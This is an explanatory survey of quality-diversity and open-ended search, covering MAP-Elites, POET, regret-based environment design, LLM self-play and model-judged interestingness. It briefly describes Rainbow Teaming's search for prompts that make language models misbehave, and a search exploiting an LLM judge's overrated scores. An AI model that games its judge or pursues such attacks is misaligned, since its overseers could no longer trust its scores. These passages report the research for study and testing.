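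The program therefore finds a set worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio. The expected number of evaluations grows at most in proportion to n²(log n + k).

Qian and colleagues then constructed a case that can trap the plain algorithm. The items are points in two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and every point is linked to every point in the other group. The aim is to choose k points that touch as many links as possible, where k is the size of the smaller group. The whole smaller group touches every link, while k points from the larger group touch only about half. But swapping a few of those k points for points in the smaller group makes the score worse, so if the population fills with sets from the larger group, the algorithm can escape only by swapping many points at once. MAP-Elites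 can avoid the trap by building up from smaller sets, which have their own cells.

The plain algorithm's expected running time in this case is exponential, but a typical run may still succeed. In the proof, one initial candidate is a trapped set, all the others exceed the limit of k points, and copies of the trapped set then fill the population. The chance of this is exponentially small, but escaping takes so long that these runs dominate the average.

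The second problem, set cover, is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain m given elements. MAP-Elites, using the number of elements covered as the feature, takes expected polynomial time to find a collection with at most ln m + 1 times the minimum weight. On some instances, the plain algorithm takes exponential expected time to get within 2ᵐ⁺¹/m times the minimum, a far looser bound.

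These proofs rely on well-chosen features. In both problems, the grid lets MAP-Elites follow the same steps as a known greedy algorithm, which builds a solution one item at a time. Bossek and Sudholt had earlier proved, among other results in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023), that a simple version of MAP-Elites finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. It does so in expected polynomial time if the feature is the number of separate pieces still to be joined. In each case, people used what they knew about the problem to choose features that preserve useful stepping stones. The proofs are weaker evidence about problems where nobody knows what those stepping stones look like.

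Pugh and colleagues warn that unsuitable features can prevent a search from finding the best solutions to very deceptive problems. They call a feature aligned with quality if finding new behaviour also tends to improve performance, as with a robot's final position in a maze. The features people find interesting are often not aligned. For example, a search for creatures with different numbers of legs does not naturally find better walkers. They propose using several behaviour descriptions in the same run, so that one can guide the search while another captures the variety people want.

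### Language models as judges

It is hard to write a formula for how good a story is or how tragic its ending is. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to make both judgements in a version of MAP-Elites. One model writes a new text, using stored texts as examples. Another judges whether the text is good or fits the topic, and the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no" determines the quality score. The answer to a further question, such as whether the text is closer to romance or to horror, determines which cell the text goes in.

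They tested the method on opinions about eating vegetables and on short stories about a spy and a politician. Over five runs of 2,000 iterations, it achieved higher QD-scores than all four baselines. These scores came from the same kind of model ratings that the search was trying to raise, so the human ratings are a more independent test.

By those ratings, the method's human QD-score was only slightly higher than that of the simplest alternative, which sampled many texts from one prompt with hand-written examples (0.772 against 0.767). People rated the simpler method's individual texts higher, at 4.13 against 3.90. The raters, who were co-authors and colleagues, did not know which method had produced each text. Their labels for the kind of text matched the model's 83% of the time and each other's 80% of the time.

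GPT-4 performed all the roles in a test on poetry. The grid had five forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, and five tones, and GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10. After 200 iterations the search had a QD-score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for generating unrelated poems and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one starting poem. But the search missed some kinds of poem. A version that told GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for did better, though no better than asking for new poems in randomly chosen forms and tones.

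Bradley and colleagues suspect that their search also exploited the judge. The model's ratings mostly matched people's, but agreed less for texts with quality scores between 0.995 and 1. MAP-Elites preserves such errors because an overrated text keeps its cell until another text gets a higher rating.

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for varied prompts that make a language model misbehave. It scores a prompt higher when the result is judged more harmful. This is almost the reverse of what its users ultimately want, which is safer models. They collect the successful attacks to learn where a model is weak.

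*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applies quality-diversity to recommendations, such as companies that Disney might buy. The pool of companies is fixed, but the possible reasons for buying one are unlimited, so each candidate is an item paired with a written reason for choosing it.

In each round, a statistical model picks an item that looks promising or differs from those already in the archive. A language model then writes a reason for recommending it, with three archived recommendations as examples. The program uses no grid to measure novelty. It finds the three archived recommendations closest in meaning to the new one, and a judge model decides whether the new one is novel compared with them. If so, it enters the archive immediately. Otherwise, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour, without knowing which is newer, and the program keeps the one the judge prefers.

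Ishida and colleagues compared QD-Rec with two simpler versions. Both picked items at random, and the second also wrote its reasons without archived examples. Each method had five runs of 1,000 evaluations in each setting. QD-Rec had the highest or joint-highest average quality in 10 of 12 settings where a model judged quality, which covered acquisitions, marketing and research papers. For Disney, with the stronger of two writing models, QD-Rec collected 214 recommendations with an average quality of 2.91 out of 10. The simpler versions collected 135 averaging 2.51 and 85 averaging 2.40.

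QD-Rec showed no clear advantage in the quality of its children's book recommendations, measured by the reader's own star ratings. With the stronger writing model, it averaged 4.15 out of 5 for one reader, while the two simpler versions averaged 4.15 and 4.17. The ratings applied only to the books, so they couldn't show whether QD-Rec gave better reasons for recommending them. All three versions used the same rule for admitting candidates to the archive, so comparing them doesn't show how much that rule contributed.

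### Does the collection have a fixed objective?

It is hard to decide whether a fixed-objective exemption should cover MAP-Elites, because its quality score is fixed but doesn't capture the aim of the whole search. The score measures how good a tall, light robot is, for example, but the people running the search want a varied collection of robots.

The collection can have a fixed objective of its own, however. If quality scores are never negative, storing a candidate never lowers the QD-score, because the program either fills an empty cell or replaces an occupant with a better one. In the four-cell example, replacing the 8 with the 7 would have reduced the total from 18 to 17, and the program refused it. MAP-Elites can therefore be described as a search that raises a fixed score for the whole archive:

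Q(M) = sum of f(x) over every candidate x stored in the archive M

This objective is more definite than novelty, because a behaviour's novelty changes as the search discovers others. The objective also has an upper limit if the grid is finite and quality has a maximum, as with the 250 points available for poetry. The search reaches that limit when every cell holds the best possible candidate.

Pugh and colleagues nevertheless distinguish quality-diversity from conventional optimisation, because it spreads across the whole behaviour space instead of converging on the best region. The two descriptions are compatible, since a search with a fixed objective can still produce thousands of different results if the objective rewards a collection. Standard MAP-Elites would therefore qualify for an exemption that required only a fixed objective. The classification matters beyond robots and poetry because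 AlphaEvolve, which searches for algorithms, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own code, keep similar archives.

A model judge makes the objective harder to inspect. The scoring rule is fixed if people choose the model and prompt beforehand and the search cannot change either, but an inspector could not learn from the prompt which texts the model overrates.

### When the search can change the features

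The argument that MAP-Elites has a fixed objective depends on the grid staying the same. In *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, Cully (2019) had a program learn the features instead, by compressing data about what the robot did into a few numbers. In two experiments, robots discovered a wide range of behaviours without prior knowledge of their bodies or surroundings. Cully reports that these behaviours were similar to those found with hand-made features, and much more diverse than those from existing unsupervised methods.

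If the program updates its features during the run, a candidate can move to another cell without changing. Suppose the four cells hold candidates scoring 8, 5, 3 and 2, and new features put the first two in the same cell. The program keeps only the 8 from that pair, so the QD-score falls from 18 to 13 even though the program is no worse at making robots. The scores before and after the update aren't comparable, because the new features change which differences count.

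QD-Rec has a related problem, even though its embedding model stays fixed during a run. This model turns text into numbers so that the program can compare meanings. When Ishida and colleagues switched to a different embedding model, measured diversity rose for every method, because the new model spread texts out more evenly. The same methods still did best on quality and archive size, but that check used only one run in each of four settings.

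A language model could also invent the features. Bradley and colleagues' system varied only the features people had named. When they asked for stories that differed in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many neglected the interaction between the two characters. They suggest asking a model which differences a person would care about, so that the search could find such gaps automatically.

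An exemption based only on f, the measure of quality, would not account for this change, because people could fix f in advance and still let the program determine which kinds of result to keep in the archive. A stricter exemption would also require people to fix the features and the grid. MAP-Elites with hand-chosen features would then qualify, but a version that revised its features during the run would not, even if both used the same quality score.

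## Environments and tasks that evolve together with the agents

MAP-Elites can fill a grid with thousands of different gaits, but the robot's task stays the same. Other methods change the task as well. A program generates mazes, obstacle courses or mathematics problems while agents learn to solve them, and it uses the solved problems as starting points for new ones.

### Passing instead of excelling

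The simplest of these methods replace the score with a minimal criterion. Every candidate that meets the criterion may reproduce, and exceeding it brings no further advantage. Lehman and Stanley proposed this in 2010 to fix novelty search, which works poorly when robots can drive out of the maze. Only robots that stayed inside could breed, and among those, selection still favoured the most novel. They also thought this was a better model of nature, where an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce.

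The strictness of the pass mark matters a great deal. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied it in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. To reproduce, a creature must leave its birthplace and settle on ground whose colours match its body closely enough. Its body then becomes part of the ground, which changes which places suit later creatures. Every creature that settles may reproduce, no matter how far its match exceeds the pass mark.

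The researchers ran this world for 350,000 reproductions at three levels of strictness, and again with no criterion. To measure variety, they divided the possible body colours into 216 bins and counted how many bins the creatures filled during a run.

| Colour match required | Runs | Average bins filled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
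| 75% | 10 | 216 | Widest range of behaviour, but less order |
| None | 10 | 216 | Stagnation in every run |

Without a criterion, the creatures eventually lost the ability even to try to settle, although the program would have accepted any attempt. Many crashed into walls. By bin count alone, these runs would score as highly as those with the 75% criterion, so the count is a poor measure of whether evolution is still producing anything that works. Results from one artificial world don't show where to set the criterion elsewhere, but they suggest that either a very strict criterion or none can halt a search.

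*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolves problems and solutions together, using one population of mazes and another of neural networks that steer robots through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The mazes became more complex, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and routes without a behaviour description or an archive of novel behaviours.

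This method has two weaknesses. It doesn't reward a network for getting better at a maze it has already solved. It also discards any maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little training.

### How POET works

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried to correct both weaknesses with *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET maintains a set of pairs, each with an environment and an agent learning to solve it. In their experiments, the environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, and each agent is a neural network that controls a two-legged robot. The robot gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or working its motors hard, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

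A short list of numbers describes each course, including the range of its stump heights and gap widths. The algorithm works as follows:

1. POET starts with one flat course and one random network.
2. In every iteration, it trains each agent a little on its own course. It tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
3. At regular intervals, it takes courses whose agents score at least 200 and makes mutated copies of them, for example with wider gaps. Each new course starts with a copy of the old course's agent.
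4. It discards new courses on which that agent scores below 50 or above 300.
5. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, using the novelty search formula with k = 5 and comparing the numbers that describe the courses instead of behaviours.
6. Starting with the most novel, it checks whether any other agent does better on the new course and assigns the best one to it. If the score is still between 50 and 300, the course joins the set. When the set is full, the oldest courses leave.
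7. At regular intervals, it also tries every agent on every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a newcomer beats the current agent, a copy of the newcomer replaces it.

Suppose an agent scores 320 on one new course, 140 on a second and 20 on a third. POET discards the first as too easy and the third as too hard. It keeps the second, even though solving it takes 230 points, to give the agent time to learn. Minimal criterion coevolution would delete that course if no other agent could solve it.

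### Following one transfer

In one run of POET, the agent on the flat course learned to move forward on its knees. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps and put a copy of the agent on it. The copy often stumbled over the stumps, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tested it on the flat course, where it beat the kneeling agent and replaced it.

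After more training on flat ground, the upright agent scored 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling agent on flat ground for 3,000 iterations with transfers switched off. It kept kneeling and scored 309.

The kneeling agent could already finish the flat course, so this transfer improved a working solution. But direct training had failed to find the better gait. The stumps were a stepping stone to it, though someone who wanted a robot to walk on flat ground would have had little reason to add them.

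Harder courses provide stronger evidence that transfers help. Wang and colleagues set thresholds for stump height, gap width and roughness at 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard benchmark. They called a course challenging if it reached one threshold, very challenging if two, and extremely challenging if all three. Three runs of POET without transfers solved no extremely challenging courses, while the normal runs solved courses at all three levels.

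Not every transfer was useful. Each normal run made nearly 19,000 attempts to replace an agent, and about 50% succeeded, some probably through lucky scores. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) therefore made the test stricter in *Enhanced POET*. A newcomer had to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after the newcomer took a training step. The success rate fell to 22%, and POET produced equally varied and difficult courses with about 80% of the computation.

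### Could agents learn these courses directly?

To test whether POET's indirect route was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same training algorithm and made five attempts at each course.

| Main obstacle | Best score in five direct attempts (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
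| Very large steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The agents typically walked to the first serious obstacle and stopped. This earned a few points for moving forward and avoided the penalty for falling. This is a case of deception, because an agent that starts trying to jump will usually fall and score worse than one that stands still.

The next comparison used a hand-made curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the obstacles in small random steps until they matched the target course. An agent moved to the next course when it scored 200, the score POET required before mutating a course. Each attempt could use as much training as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors. The curriculum often solved challenging courses but fell well short on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones.

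These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved, and the Picbreeder experiment had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course specified in advance. The curriculum's computing budget also didn't count much of the POET run, which took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The results are good evidence that following many branching paths can find solutions that one sensible path misses, but weaker evidence that POET solves a given problem efficiently.

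### Enhanced POET and the supply of new courses

The original POET could vary only a few obstacle types, so it would eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* describes the ground with a small neural network, much as Picbreeder does with pictures. The network takes a horizontal position and returns a height. It can grow by mutation, so the landscapes can become more intricate without a fixed list of obstacle types.

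That change caused a problem for the novelty ranking, which had compared courses by their obstacle numbers. The new version compares courses by how agents rank on them. POET runs all its current and archived agents on each course and clips extreme scores, since an agent that fails completely or has already mastered the course has little to learn from it. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and measures the distance between the courses' lists of ranks.

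Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have ranks 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. On slightly rougher ground, all three score worse but finish in the same order, so the distance between the two courses is 0. On a course with high stumps, C does best because it walks with one leg raised, A comes second and B last. The ranks are now 0, −0.5 and 0.5, and the distance from flat ground is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. POET would treat the stumps, but not the rougher ground, as a new kind of challenge.

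People no longer have to choose the features that distinguish one course from another, but matching the results of the hand-designed measure on the original obstacle courses took about 82% more computation.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with direct training. They chose three courses from each of five runs, one that POET had solved early, one from the middle and one from late in the run, each with the lowest starting score in its group. They tried two training algorithms on each of the 15 courses, directly and with a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%. These methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, and neither algorithm solved any late course by direct training.

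To measure whether a run keeps producing new challenges, they proposed counting the novel environments it creates and solves. An environment enters the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run, including archived ones.
- POET later solves it.

The first condition excludes courses that old agents could already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones. Over five runs of each version, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each of these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

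Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which need more training before POET can mutate them. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because there must be a limit to the terrain a two-legged robot can cross. The comparison changed the landscapes, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so it can't separate their effects. The count also doesn't measure whether people would find a course interesting, which some later systems use a language model to judge.

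Even Enhanced POET mostly produced specialists. When the researchers tested the agents from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80, most did poorly on courses other than their own, including easier ones from earlier in the run.

### Regret as a target

POET's limits of 50 and 300 make sense only for this robot and this scoring system. Researchers in unsupervised environment design, which automates the choice of training environments, have looked for a more general way to find tasks of the right difficulty.

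An obvious approach is to train a second network to build environments in which the agent fails. But the easiest way to make an agent fail is to build a maze with no way through. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by adding a third network. In their method, PAIRED, an adversary builds an environment θ, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, both attempt it. The adversary and the antagonist try to raise the following quantity, and the protagonist tries to lower it:

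regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

Here U is an agent's total reward. True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible agent, which is unknown, so the antagonist stands in for it.

For example, an agent might earn up to 1 point for solving a maze, and less the longer it takes. In an impossible maze both agents earn 0, so regret is 0. If the antagonist solves a long maze and the protagonist fails, they might earn 0.6 and 0, so regret is 0.6. With a short maze, the same outcome might give a regret of 0.9. The adversary therefore does best by building the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder ones.

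Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together can't raise regret and the protagonist can't lower it, the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret. If success always gives clearly more reward than failure, and some single policy can solve every solvable environment, then a policy that minimises worst-case regret will also solve them all. Training may never reach this equilibrium, though, so the proof doesn't guarantee these results in any actual run.

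In tests on human-designed mazes they had never seen, PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their reward solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, respectively. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

Training an adversary to build good environments from nothing is hard. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced the adversary with mutation. Their method, ACCEL, keeps a store of environments with high estimated regret, trains one agent on them, makes small edits to them and keeps the edited versions that also have high regret. It estimates regret from how far the agent's results exceed the agent's own predictions. In the maze experiments, the environments began as empty rooms and gradually gained walls and longer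 routes. On mazes much larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of trials, compared with 25% for the next best method, which selected random mazes by regret without editing them.

ACCEL also produced walking courses comparable in difficulty to POET's, using less than 0.5% as many simulation steps. But its single agent solved only 12% of randomly generated extremely challenging courses and had little success on six courses that the researchers rebuilt from POET's results. This test was harder than the one POET's agents had passed, because the rebuilt courses varied from trial to trial, while each POET agent had practised on one exact layout. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a trade-off in which POET's specialists may solve courses that a generalist can't, but may be useless on others.

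Regret gives these methods a formal target that POET lacks. The formula is fixed before training, but an environment's regret changes as the agent learns, much as a behaviour's novelty changes during novelty search. The target also implies an end point. An agent that performed as well as possible in every environment would have zero regret in all of them, so the search could not use regret to choose between environments.

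### Large task spaces

How long such a process can continue depends partly on how many tasks it can express. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), by DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, addressed this with XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds with different terrain, objects and players. It combines simple conditions into goals, such as holding one object while keeping an opponent away from another. The final generation of agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

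The training program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent and adjusted its selection rules as training went on. The agents could then make some progress on games they had never seen, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. People had written the rules for building worlds and goals, so the program could combine their elements in a vast number of ways but couldn't invent a goal that the rules couldn't express.

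### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can write tasks in ordinary language or code, which removes much of that restriction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the term self-play for training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. In the "zero-data" form, training starts with a base model and no collection of problems, though the base model has already learned from a great deal of human writing.

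In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles, proposer and solver. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The proposer hides one of the three, and the solver must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python then runs the code to check the answer, so no person or other model has to mark it.

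The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If it succeeds in six, the reward is 0.25, and if it always or never succeeds, the reward is zero. Like POET's limits of 50 and 300, this rule discourages tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it gives larger rewards for harder tasks that the solver can still sometimes complete. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests by about 10 percentage points.

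*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to mathematics problems whose answers no program checks. One copy of a model writes problems and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer is treated as correct. The problem-writing copy receives a reward of 1 − 2 × |s − ½|, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that agree with that answer, so the reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests.

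But the answers became less reliable as the problems became harder. About 79% of the answers used for training were correct in the first round, and only about 63% were correct by the third. The solver was therefore learning from more mistakes, which limits how far the process can go unless something else checks the answers.

Such a process can also lose variety, because a proposer rewarded only for difficulty can keep writing versions of one problem that is hard enough. R-Zero penalises repeated problems for this reason, and POET's novelty ranking also guards against this. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-improvement tends to be stronger where the checks are more reliable. They rank formal verifiers as the most reliable check and a model's assessment of itself as the least, and they list loss of diversity among the characteristic failures when checks are weak.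 Most of those papers are very recent, so they are better evidence of where current methods fail than of any permanent limit.

### Who writes the objective?

Each POET agent has an objective in the ordinary sense, because training raises its score U(π, θ), where π is the agent and θ is the course it trains on. People fixed U before the run, including the points for moving forward and the penalty for falling, but POET supplies θ. Someone could therefore know U and still be unable to predict whether, a week later, the program will reward robots for climbing stairs or for jumping gaps.

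In these experiments people also fixed the range of possible courses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a later version could evolve the reward function along with the course. The search would then generate U as well, and people would set only the rules for accepting new environments.

An exemption for systems with fixed objectives would cover POET, PAIRED and *Absolute Zero* if it required only a fixed scoring rule. If it also required a fixed set of tasks chosen by people, it would exclude all three and any game-playing program that trains on levels it generates itself.

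*R-Zero* is harder to classify. Its reward formula is fixed, and so is the rule that the most common answer counts as correct. But the model being trained supplies those answers, so each update can change which answer to the same problem earns a reward.

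## Interestingness judged by a model

POET and *Absolute Zero* filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard, and POET also favours new ones. These filters don't stop a search from filling up with trivial tasks. A robot that can kick a ball into a goal can learn to kick it into a goal ten centimetres to the left, then one ten centimetres further along. There are endless tasks like this, each new and requiring a little learning. Researchers first tried to write formulas to identify which tasks deserve attention. More recently, they have used language models to judge which tasks people would find interesting.

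### Learning progress and compression progress

An agent's learning progress on a task is the recent change in its success rate. The success rate stays flat on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks it can't yet do, so a program that favours high learning progress avoids both. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, calculate it in three steps:

1. They test the agent on every task at regular intervals and rescale its success rate, so that 0 is the rate of an agent acting at random and 1 is perfect.
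2. They keep a running average of these results, p_recent, in which each new test counts for 10%. They then average p_recent in the same way to get p_gradual, which lags behind it.
3. They compare the two averages:

learning progress = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − 2p))

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. Averages of 0.2 and 0.1 give a learning progress of 0.19, while averages of 0.9 and 0.8, which are equally far apart, give 0.015. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the program also returns to tasks the agent is forgetting.

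The formula wrongly favours repetitive tasks. As an agent gets better at collecting wood, its success rate at "collect seven pieces of wood" rises, so the program has it practise that task and then "collect eight pieces of wood". Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that rearranges silverware indefinitely because each arrangement is slightly different.

Compression progress, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, covers observations as well as tasks. A learner tries to store everything it has observed, h, in as few bits as possible. Let C(h, p) be the number of bits it needs with its current method of compression, p. When learning improves the method, the interest of what it learned is the number of bits saved on the same data:

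compression progress = C(h, p_old) − C(h, p_new)

If a learner needs 10,000 bits to encode a series of observations, and 6,000 after it finds a pattern in them, its progress is 4,000 bits. Television static scores zero because no method can compress it. A pattern the learner already knows also scores zero, because it saves no additional bits. Measuring progress therefore has an advantage over formulas that reward surprise, which keep rewarding static because it stays unpredictable.

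But compression progress doesn't distinguish important patterns from pointless ones. Someone could generate millions of tables of numbers, each from a different arbitrary rule. Working out each rule would save bits, but none of the rules would be useful anywhere else. Both formulas measure only how a learner is changing, not what is worth learning.

### How OMNI chooses the next task

Zhang and colleagues thought that a language model might supply what the formulas lack, because people write constantly about what interests and bores them, and the model has read a great deal of it. They use the term model of interestingness for a model that a program consults in this way. Their method, OMNI, keeps learning progress as a first filter and adds the model as a second:

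1. The program measures the agent's learning progress on each task in a list and gives tasks with more progress a higher weight.
2. It takes the task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
3. It asks the model which of the remaining tasks are boring, given those already labelled interesting.
4. It takes the most successful task that still has no label, labels that interesting too, and asks again, until every task has a label.
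5. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and draws the agent's next tasks at random in proportion to the weights.
6. After more training, it tests the agent and repeats the whole procedure.

Suppose the tasks "collect five wood", "make a wooden pickaxe" and "place a table" have learning-progress weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With these weights alone, the agent would get the wood task 60% of the time. If the model labels that task boring, its share falls to 0.15%, and the shares of the pickaxe and table tasks rise to about 75% and 25%.

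The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues selected 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which required repeating the interesting ones, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The second test used BabyAI, a grid of rooms containing coloured objects, with 1,364 tasks made by stringing instructions together. In each test, the model received a list of tasks the agent could already do well and a list of tasks to label.

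The third test used a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, and the researchers let GPT-4 invent the tasks. Given what the agent could and couldn't do, GPT-4 generated three tasks at a time and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. When an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple, the new tasks were to slice the potato, pick up the knife and find the coffee machine. The other methods used randomly generated tasks.

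The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. An agent had learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time, or more than 60% in the kitchen.

| Tasks chosen by | Crafter: interesting tasks (of 15) | Crafter: interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and the model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

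OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them. Making tools, for example, requires an agent to collect a lot of wood.

These results show that filtering out repetition helps, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model can judge what is interesting. In Crafter, the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and the prompt revealed their rule. One of its worked examples marked "collect 2 wood" as uninteresting for an agent that could already collect wood. OMNI also outperformed the rival methods when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks under different names. The kitchen prompt contained no examples, but the rival methods there were working with random tasks of up to ten steps, most of which were too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting tasks the agent could do.

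### OMNI-EPIC: writing the task as well

POET can change the ground under its robot but not what earns the robot points. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let a language model write both. Their program keeps an archive of tasks the agents have learned and tasks they have failed. In each round:

1. The program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, including failures.
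2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task in plain language.
3. A model turns the proposal into Python code that builds the simulated world, moves its parts, hands out rewards and ends the attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five chances to fix it.
4. A second judgement compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive. If the model finds it uninteresting, the program throws it away.
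5. An agent trains on the task, starting from the skills of the agent that solved the most similar one.
6. A separate piece of model-written code checks whether the agent succeeded. After a failure, the model can make the task easier and try again, and if the agent never succeeds, the task enters the archive as a failure.

The separate check in step 6 matters because rewards often have to encourage more than the final result. For "run forward", the reward might favour speed and a regular gait, while the check only tests whether the robot got far enough. The agent never trains on the check, so it is less likely to learn to pass it without doing the task.

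In one run, a simulated wheeled robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the program then combined the two. When the robot couldn't push a box to a target on a moving platform, the program left the pushing out of later platform tasks. In that run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the model rejected one. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the program's verdict on success 72.7% of the time. An archive built on such verdicts will contain a fair number of tasks that no agent has solved, and the program uses them as stepping stones.

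Faldor and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of OMNI-EPIC, one without its archive and one without any request for interesting tasks. The full version produced significantly more varied tasks than either. It also scored higher on a count of new tasks created and solved, adapted from the one Wang and colleagues devised for Enhanced POET. But the adapted count included a task only if a language model judged it interesting, so that comparison partly measures whether a search guided by such a model produces tasks that such a model rates as interesting. The result on variety is better evidence, but it came from runs that skipped training and assumed the agents would succeed at every task, so it concerns the tasks generated and not what agents can learn from them.

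### Simulated life and research ideas

Vision models can do similar work where candidates are easier to look at than to describe. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched for simulations with lifelike behaviour, such as flocks of simple particles and grids of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. One search looks for a simulation that comes to resemble a written description. Another compares each picture a simulation produces with the most similar earlier one and favours simulations that keep producing something different. A third collects simulations that differ from one another. The searches found new patterns in well-studied systems, and cellular rules that the researchers describe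 as open-ended, like Conway's Game of Life.

CLIP provides the behaviour description, which people had to choose by hand in novelty search. An ordinary formula then scores each pattern from that description, so CLIP is not used to judge whether a pattern is interesting.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) relies much more directly on a model's opinion. A language model proposes machine-learning experiments and scores each idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It searches the literature to discard ideas that have already been published, then runs experiments and writes a paper. The literature search tests the novelty score and the experiments test feasibility, but nothing outside the model tests whether an idea was interesting.

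### What mathematicians single out

Testing a model's judgment of what is interesting requires comparing it with choices people have made. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) does this for mathematics, using Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. The human choices are the main results that contributors name in each file, several lists of well-known theorems, and the theorems that have acquired names. Gangloff asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from 2024, to rate how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, without showing it the theorem's name. Gangloff also rated the theorems with a simple formula based on measurable features, such as the length of the proof and the number of layers of earlier results the theorem builds on.

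In each pair of theorems from the same subfield, people had singled out one and not the other. The table shows how often each method ranked the singled-out theorem higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Ranked by | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Model, shown only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
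| Formula combining the features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
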